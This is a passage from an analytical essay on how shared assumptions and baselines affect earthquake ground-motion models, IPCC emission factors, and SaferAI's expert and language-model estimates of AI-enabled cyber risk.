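Other similarities come from shared decisions. All five models describe the soil by the average speed of one type of seismic wave in the top 30 metres. The programme chose this measure early because the data are widely available, building codes already use it, and no other single measure had clearly performed better. Four of the five teams also left out directivity, the stronger shaking in the direction in which a fault breaks, until researchers had compared the available ways of calculating it. Both decisions were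 reasonable, but if either was a mistake, comparing the models with each other won't reveal it.

Bozorgnia and colleagues acknowledge that interaction between the teams improved the data and the models but may also have made the models more alike than separate work would have. Hazard analysts commonly treat the differences between models as a measure of what seismologists don't know, so if all five curves happened to cross at a certain magnitude and distance, the measured uncertainty there would be zero. The developers therefore recommended that users add a minimum amount of uncertainty.

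Al Atik and Youngs (2014) worked out how much uncertainty to add. Each team had fitted its equation to a limited number of recordings, so a different sample of earthquakes would have given a somewhat different equation. Al Atik and Youngs used statistical theory to calculate the size of this error for each model, and from these errors derived a minimum standard deviation that depends on the earthquake's magnitude, the type of fault and the period of the shaking, but not on distance. They then turned each of the five models into three versions, one unchanged, one higher and one lower, weighted to approximate a normal curve, which made 15 models in total.

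Suppose all five models predict a peak acceleration of 0.30 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and the added standard deviation is 0.1 on the natural log scale. A common three-point approximation places the outer versions at the 5th and 95th percentiles, with a weight of 18.5% each. The predictions are then about 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 g. The central estimate is unchanged, but the analysis now includes the possibility that all five models are wrong.

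The added spread can also change the hazard that engineers design for, because they often use the mean of all the calculated hazard curves. *Relative contributions of different sources of epistemic uncertainty on seismic hazard* (O'Donnell, Stewart and Milner, 2024) reports that if the estimated yearly rate of strong shaking follows a log-normal distribution, the mean is 13% above the median when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 65% above when it is 1. Models that agree too closely would therefore lower the mean hazard as well as narrow the range around it.

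O'Donnell and colleagues calculated the total uncertainty in predicted shaking at two university campuses in California, combining the uncertainty from ground-motion models, soil and fault behaviour. At Berkeley, beside a major fault, the standard deviation ranged from about 0.2 for rapid vibrations to 0.6 for slow ones, equivalent to factors of 1.2 to 1.8. At Davis it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They also tested a simpler calculation that applies Al Atik and Youngs's minimum to the uncertainty from ground-motion models and soil.

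The minimum measures the error from having a limited number of recordings, but little of the error that would come from a wrong assumption shared by all five models. Nobody ran a second set of teams in isolation, so it is also unknown how much interaction between the teams affected the results. The 2014 US hazard maps used a different adjustment, which varied with distance as well as magnitude, as shown by the code in OpenQuake, an open-source program for earthquake risk. How much uncertainty to add is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

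The adjustment matters beyond the five teams because the national maps use their models. *Implementation of NGA-West2 ground motion models* (Rezaeian, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) found that the new models changed the mapped shaking by 5–20% at most sites in the western United States. Standard procedures don't settle how wide the uncertainty should be either. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 hazard studies of individual sites, half of which followed a well-known set of guidelines, and found that following them did not always make the uncertainties more consistent.

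### The IPCC's default emission factors

The IPCC writes the rules that governments use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. These rules are a very widely shared model with default values, since nearly two hundred states have agreed to report under the UN climate convention. Governments usually estimate emissions rather than measuring the gas that leaves each chimney. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity.

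The IPCC's *2006 Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* divide estimation methods into three tiers. At Tier 1, a country uses the default emission factors in the guidelines. At Tier 2, it usually keeps the same formula but uses factors that reflect its own fuels and industries. At Tier 3, it uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants. Under the guidelines, countries should use a higher tier for their most important sources if they can, so the defaults are meant as a starting point.

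Coal shows why national data matter. The carbon released by a tonne of coal depends on the coal's heat content, the carbon per unit of heat, and the share of that carbon that burns. High-ash coal contains less heat and less carbon per tonne, so a default based on coal with less ash will overstate its emissions if an analyst multiplies that default by the number of tonnes.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China*, analysed 602 samples from China's 100 largest coal-mining areas. They reported that emission factors for Chinese coal were on average 40% below the IPCC defaults. Their factor was about 0.50 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal, compared with a default of 0.71, a difference of 30% relative to the default or 43% relative to the measured value.

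The effect on China's total was smaller. Liu and colleagues estimated the country's 2013 emissions from fossil fuels and cement at 2.49 billion tonnes of carbon, 14% less than other prominent inventories. They also found that China used about 10% more energy from 2000 to 2012 than national statistics showed. The errors in the emission factor and in energy use partly cancelled, as the errors in the DICE climate module did, so correcting only the emission factor would have made the total too low.

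The size of the correction depends on which values an inventory used before. Most of the gap between 0.50 and 0.71 comes from the low heat content of Chinese coal. The guidelines tell countries to use their own heat values where they have them, even at Tier 1, and China's official inventory already used national data on coal. For an inventory that counts coal by heat instead of by weight, the new measurements would lower the estimate by only about 3%, because Liu and colleagues found slightly more carbon per unit of heat than the default but a lower share burned, 92% instead of 98%.

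The amount of coal China burned was also in dispute, and laboratory samples can settle only the coal's carbon content. Later in 2015, China's revised statistics showed that it had burned up to 17% more coal in some years than previously reported. In *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO₂ emissions*, Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew (2016) examined a reported 2.9% fall in coal consumption in 2014. They found that the energy obtained from coal had hardly changed, so the fall in tonnes did not mean a similar fall in emissions.

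Liu and colleagues could test a default emission factor against several hundred coal samples, whereas checking the frequency of a tank rupture would take millions of tank-years. A country that doubts a default emission factor can pay for samples, publish the results and move to Tier 2 without waiting for every other country to agree. Others can then repeat the measurements.

This freedom creates a different problem if countries measure only when they expect to benefit. Suppose two countries each report 100 million tonnes of emissions with the default factor, but the true figures are 80 and 120. Their combined total of 200 is correct. If the first country measures its coal and the second keeps the default, the total falls to 180, which is 10% too low, even though the first country's data have improved. The guidelines' rule that countries should use higher tiers for their most important sources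 helps to prevent this if reviewers enforce it for countries whose reported emissions would rise.

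## Quantitative AI risk models and the baselines they give their experts

Nobody can collect data on attacks that use future AI systems, so risk modellers ask experts what such systems would change. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, did this for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models in enough detail to trace where the experts' answers depended on numbers that SaferAI had supplied.

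### From scenario to simulation

The method has six steps, which Murray and colleagues explain in a companion methodology paper. The team first picks a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. It then divides the scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of getting through each stage of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack. Next, it gives every parameter a baseline value for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI.

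The fourth step is to choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that measures how capable an AI system is. Experts then estimate the parameters again, assuming that attackers have an AI system that can solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. They do this for about five difficulty levels. The difference from the baseline is the effect of AI.

The last step is a simulation. The team converts each expert's best guesses and ranges into probability curves. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's curves and combines the values. Many runs together give a distribution of yearly damage in dollars. Because each run uses a single expert, the distribution reflects disagreement between experts. An error in a number that all the experts share causes no disagreement, so the distribution reflects it only if the ranges around that number are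 wide enough.

A wrong baseline distorts some results more than others. Suppose every expert thinks that AI would double the number of attackers. If the baseline is 100 when the true number is 200, the estimated damage in dollars is half what it should be, but the ratio between the risk with and without AI is still correct. With probabilities, the ratio can also be wrong, because they can't exceed 100%. AI can at most double the chance of getting through a stage with a baseline of 50%, and it can raise a baseline of 85% by a factor of only 1.18. A baseline that is too high therefore sets too low a limit on how much AI can increase the risk in the model.

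### Where the shared numbers enter

SaferAI took its baselines from crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers publish very little, mostly about successful attacks, and that sources often give widely different values for the same statistic. One specialist reviewed each finished baseline model, and the team usually accepted any changes. Any error that reviewer missed was passed on to everyone who later worked with the model.

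Murray and colleagues list anchoring as a limitation of this review, because an expert who is given a finished model may choose values closer to it than one who builds a model from scratch. They suggest that several experts could build their own models and then try to reach a consensus, though this would be more expensive.

The expert panel also knew the baselines before estimating the effect of AI. The panel was asked how much AI would change a probability, and experts who agreed about AI could still give different answers if they assumed different starting points. Giving them all the same baseline avoids this problem, but it also means that the panel does not provide an independent check on the baseline.

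SaferAI did not ask the panel for new estimates of any probability with a baseline of 85% or more, so every expert shares those values by design. This rule saves a lot of work, because one model can require 50 estimates from each expert in each round, all with ranges and written reasons, and the process takes weeks or months. If the baselines are right, the error it introduces is small, since AI could raise the combined probability of three such stages by a factor of at most 1.63. But if the true value for one of them is 50%, AI could double it, and the panel would have no chance to report that.

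### A reviewer with three false values

SaferAI tested whether its reviewers would notice a bad baseline. Murray and colleagues took a model with twelve probabilities, changed three of them and rewrote the supporting arguments to match. They sent it to one of their cybersecurity reviewers, warning the reviewer that it might contain deliberately false values.

| Altered stage | Original value and range | False value and range | Reviewer's response |
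|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | Probably a little high; suggested 60% (40–80%) |
| Second | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | A little high; no figure |
| Third | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Did not expect a serious obstacle; no figure |

*The three altered probabilities in SaferAI's test.*

The reviewer objected to all three false values, each time suggesting a change toward the original. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. The test does show that he read the model critically. It is weaker evidence of how well he could tell false values from genuine ones, because the published log covers only the altered stages. If he objected only to those three, he did very well, since a random pick of three of the twelve would be right once in 220 tries. If he objected to nine of the twelve, he had a 38% chance of including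 all three by luck.

The warning also made his task easier than a normal review, and the changes were large, ranging from 20 to 65 percentage points. A reviewer who trusts the model might well overlook a smaller error.

His answer for the first stage is consistent with anchoring, but it doesn't show whether the false value influenced him, because we don't know what he would have said without seeing a number. SaferAI had changed its own estimate of 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. If he would otherwise have said 50%, the false value pulled him 10 of the 35 points towards it, or 0.29, which is close to what psychologists find in the laboratory. The pull would be 20 of 45 points, or 0.44, if he would have said 40%, and zero if he would have said 60%. The ends of his range don't settle the matter either, because his lower limit is halfway between the original and the false one, while his upper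 limit is below both.

To measure how much the false number influenced the reviewer, SaferAI would have needed his own estimate from before he saw the model, or several reviewers randomly assigned to the true and false versions. Even then, it would have needed to keep the arguments the same in both versions, because the reviewer received a false argument along with the false number, and either could have influenced him.

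All three changes also crossed the 85% line. Two of the probabilities rose from below it to on or above it. If an error like that got through the review, SaferAI would drop the stage from the panel's questionnaire, and the experts would have no chance to correct it. The third probability fell below the line, so that change would have added a question and given the panel another chance to find the error.

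### The nine experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Following the IDEA protocol, they gave two rounds of estimates for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. People with a strong record in forecasting led an online discussion between the rounds.

One expert gave an answer three times lower than the baseline. Murray and colleagues think the expert may have ignored the baseline, which they take as a sign that experts may not use all the information they receive. The expert may instead have thought the baseline was far too high. An organiser who removed such answers as mistakes would increase agreement in the panel but could also discard its only evidence against the baseline.

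The experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be because probabilities have an upper limit. The baseline adds a lower limit when no expert thinks AI would reduce the probability. If the baseline for a stage is 70%, for example, every answer has to lie between 70% and 100%, so the highest can be at most 1.43 times the lowest. Experts with very different views of AI will still appear to agree. The number of attackers has no such upper limit, and estimates of it varied more as the hypothetical AI system became more capable.

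Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. The researchers regard a high correlation as a sensible response to disagreement among equally informed people, but caution that all the experts might be far from the truth. This caution matters more when experts share a baseline, because the baseline may have moved the group's average in the wrong direction. An expert who confidently rejects the baseline would then score poorly on this measure but could still be right.

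### Two groups and a baseline of 25%

An earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), shows more clearly how experts' answers converge, because it includes every estimate from before and after the discussion. Experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of AI. They did this for five AI systems in turn, each able to solve a harder benchmark task than the last. The study gave all of them a baseline of 25%, the probability of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

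The experts worked in two separate groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it. Murray and colleagues excluded two people who misunderstood the question. The published estimates come from seven experts for the first two tasks and five for the others.

| Task, from easiest to hardest | Range in group A | Range in group B | Gap between group averages |
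|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 → 1 | 50 → 4.5 | 11.8 → 1.3 |
| 2 | 20 → 10 | 4.9 → 1 | 15.6 → 13.8 |
| 3 | 20 → 13 | 0 → 0 | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| 4 | 20 → 5 | 3 → 0 | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| 5 | 10 → 5 | 1 → 0 | 32.5 → 33.7 |

*Percentage points before and after discussion, calculated from the individual estimates.*

Discussion narrowed the range of estimates within a group every time its members had disagreed. The gap between the groups hardly changed for the second and third tasks, and it grew for the two hardest tasks. After discussing task 4, the members of group A gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while both members of group B gave exactly 33%. Someone who saw only one group's results would have thought the experts closely agreed.

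After the discussion, the two groups' averages for task 4 were 58.3% and 33%, so whatever the true probability is, at least one group missed it by 12.7 points or more. Before the discussion, that minimum was 9.1 points. At least one group therefore ended up agreeing more closely on an answer that was far from the true value.

The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI system that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving the benchmark's tidy puzzles was weak evidence of being able to do the messier work of making real malware. In the notes on the last task, one member of group B wrote that, after the discussion, "I should be anchoring more on" how well the task represented a real network. The expert used "anchoring" to refer to an argument, not a number. The note also shows that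 the first estimates for later tasks were no longer independent, because the experts had already discussed the earlier tasks together.

The study is small, and the organisers did not assign people to the groups at random. They separated colleagues from the same organisation and mixed the public and private sectors. Group B's members may have been more sceptical from the start. Discussion also helped in at least one case. The 50-point range for the first task came from an expert who wrote 75% and then changed it to 30%, which looks more like correcting a misreading than conforming to the group.

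None of the 58 published estimates is below the 25% baseline, and some early ones are 25.1% and 25.5%. People rarely write 25.1% when they estimate a probability from nothing, so these experts probably started from the baseline and added a little. That was reasonable, because an expert who thinks an AI system offers almost no help should stay close to the baseline. But the study had no second group with a different baseline, so it can't distinguish such experts from those who were merely anchored.

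Some participants also noticed that they felt inclined to raise the probability with each task because the tasks were ordered by increasing difficulty. Their previous answer may then have acted as a second anchor, so a steady rise in their estimates could partly be an artifact of the questionnaire.

### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI had human estimates for only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight, it used LLM estimators, which are large language models that estimate parameters in place of human experts. The team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

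Murray and colleagues compared the estimators with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. The estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. If two parameters are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the estimators did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

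The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because the people and the language model received the same baselines and their answers could not exceed 100%. If the baseline is 75% and the panel says 79%, an estimator that repeats the baseline is also within 6% of the panel. It would be useful to know how much better the LLM estimators did than that. Quantities are a harder test, and the people and the model did not agree closely on them.

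The LLM estimates also varied less than the human ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimators may genuinely have agreed, or that the five imaginary specialists may have been less diverse than real ones. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because all five are the same language model with the same training. They probably share many errors and may carry little more information than one estimator. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results, perhaps because each copy of the model had little information that the others lacked.

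### The baseline in the prompt

SaferAI's instructions to the language model, published with the methodology paper, refer to the baseline several times. They give the baseline success rate as a measure of what attackers can do without AI and mention it again in the advice on setting the lowest and highest plausible values. Near the end, the model must calculate the ratio and the difference between its estimate and the baseline and check whether they make sense, after which it may change its answer.

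This is a sensible check for arithmetic mistakes and wild guesses. But it resembles the habit that Birge described among physicists, who looked harder for errors when a result was far from the accepted value. An estimate near the baseline will pass the check easily, even if the baseline is wrong. Another question in the instructions, whether the success rate agrees with real-world expectations, works against this.

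SaferAI also tested whether the estimator was consistent. Murray and colleagues gave it two benchmarks that measure similar abilities and compared the estimates for AI systems with known scores on both. The estimated effects of AI were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. They could be this close because the estimator interpreted both benchmarks correctly, or because it never moved far from the baseline, which would make any two of its answers close. Which explanation is better depends on how large the estimated effects were. If AI typically added 30 points, a difference of 3.6 is small, but if it added four, the difference could be nearly as large as the effect itself.

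In another test, the estimator agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, presumably those from the March study. Because the two groups disagreed so widely, the estimator had two chances to match, and agreeing with one of them is weaker evidence than agreeing with a single panel.

The estimators did not copy everything they received. In some scenarios they kept their best guesses near the baseline but gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones in the prompt. This can lower the estimated risk even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is

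(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 100. Its average is (1 + 40 + 100)/6 = 23.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5–20, the average falls to (5 + 40 + 20)/6 = 10.8. AI then appears to have halved the number of attackers, although the estimator's best guess is still 10.

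Something similar happened in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage fell below the baseline when attackers got the best AI systems of 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the narrow ranges and partly to the estimators' argument that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. An estimator can therefore anchor on the middle of a baseline and still ignore how uncertain that baseline is.

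Murray and colleagues write that comparing independent experiments can increase trust in the process but cannot rule out that both methods are wrong. They therefore want to publish predictions in advance and compare them with controlled studies of how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks, and they also hope to use data on real attacks. For example, one of their models predicts that once AI systems master a certain benchmark, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough that security companies should notice.

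### Testing language models on known scores

Researchers outside SaferAI tested language models on questions with known answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play panels of five experts and predict how well AI systems had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers hid one system's score, showed the panel the others, and compared its prediction with the hidden score.

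Two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Always guessing the average of the visible scores would have given errors of 12 to 20 points. But the panels' ranges were too narrow, containing the true score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, leaving the panels with only numbers. On the two benchmarks with a single score per system, the correlation between predictions and true scores fell from 0.97 and 0.92 to −0.22 and −0.40. A language model that relies on the numbers it is given would be expected to produce negative correlations. If three systems scored 10, 20 and 60, for example, the average of the visible scores is 15 when the 60 is hidden and 40 when the 10 is hidden, so a prediction near that average is low when the true score is high.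 Lorenz and Fritz confirm from the model's written reasons that it looked for numerical patterns.

Staying close to the average is reasonable when the numbers are the only information. More importantly, the panels moved away from it once they had names to reason about. Their errors also limit how strong the remaining pull towards the average could have been. On the benchmark CyberGym, which appeared after both models' training data ended, repeating the visible average would give an error of 16.7 points, while the two models missed by 4.9 and 5.6. If the pull caused all of their error, its strength would be about 0.3. It was probably weaker, because some of the error must have had other causes.

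This is encouraging, but the language models had a good deal of information about the AI systems whose scores they predicted. Neither they nor anyone else has nearly as much information about how often a criminal group gets through one stage of an attack. For such a parameter, the baseline may be nearly all the models have to go on, which makes the task more like the version of the test without names.

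Lorenz and Fritz also had their panels of language models repeat three studies that had used human experts, including both of SaferAI's. The models' answers agreed with the experts' on most quantities and differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts. Lorenz and Fritz regard this only as supporting evidence, since human experts can be wrong too. The agreement also calls for caution because Fritz co-authored SaferAI's cyber report. In addition, the language models in the malware study received the same 25% baseline as the human experts, so a match could not reveal an error in that baseline.

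In the ransomware study, the language models' answers to one question differed systematically from the humans'. Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to an ambiguous instruction, clarified the wording and ran the question again, and the answers were then consistent. The correction may well have been right, but they looked for a problem because the answers disagreed. Nobody had a reason to reread the questions on which humans and models agreed, though these could have been just as ambiguous.

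Using a language model in place of human experts would also make it easy to measure anchoring directly. Because every input is in the prompt, a team could run the same question a thousand times with a baseline of 25% and a thousand times with 50%, describing both figures as placeholders. A human panel of that size would not be feasible. The result would apply only to that language model and set of instructions, so the team would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either.

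### Who sets the baseline and who sets the formula

Modellers can avoid a shared baseline by asking each expert for their own. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI systems had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

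These experts may have anchored on their own first answer when giving the second. But each had a different anchor, so this would not draw the group towards a number chosen by the organisers. However, the results are harder to interpret. An expert who goes from 0.1% to 0.5% and one who goes from 1% to 5% agree that AI multiplies the risk by five, but disagree tenfold about how large the risk is. SaferAI's design would have shown only their agreement about the multiplier.

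The formula can hide disagreement in the same way. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the forum post in which SaferAI presented its method, objected to the argument that experts reach a consensus more easily on narrow questions. He wrote that if experts agree on all the narrow questions but not on the total risk, they must disagree about the model. Asking them only the narrow questions then hides a large uncertainty behind a model that the organisers chose.

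Suppose two experts fill in SaferAI's form identically, and the formula gives a tenfold increase in damage from AI. One expects a threefold increase because companies would improve their defences after the first attacks. The other expects a thirtyfold increase because the profits would attract new criminals. The formula leaves out both effects, which the commenter named as important omissions, so the experts appear to agree even though their expectations differ by a factor of ten.

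SaferAI's researchers replied that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and that a broad question would let each of them imagine a different scenario. They cited an elicitation textbook that favours splitting questions up, but noted that the studies behind its advice are old. They also accepted that their models don't capture how attackers and defenders respond to each other, and that it might be useful to let experts bring their own interpretations. They would like to ask for both direct and split-up estimates, and use the direct ones to find where the detailed model is unrealistic. So far they have lacked the money and the experts' time to do it.
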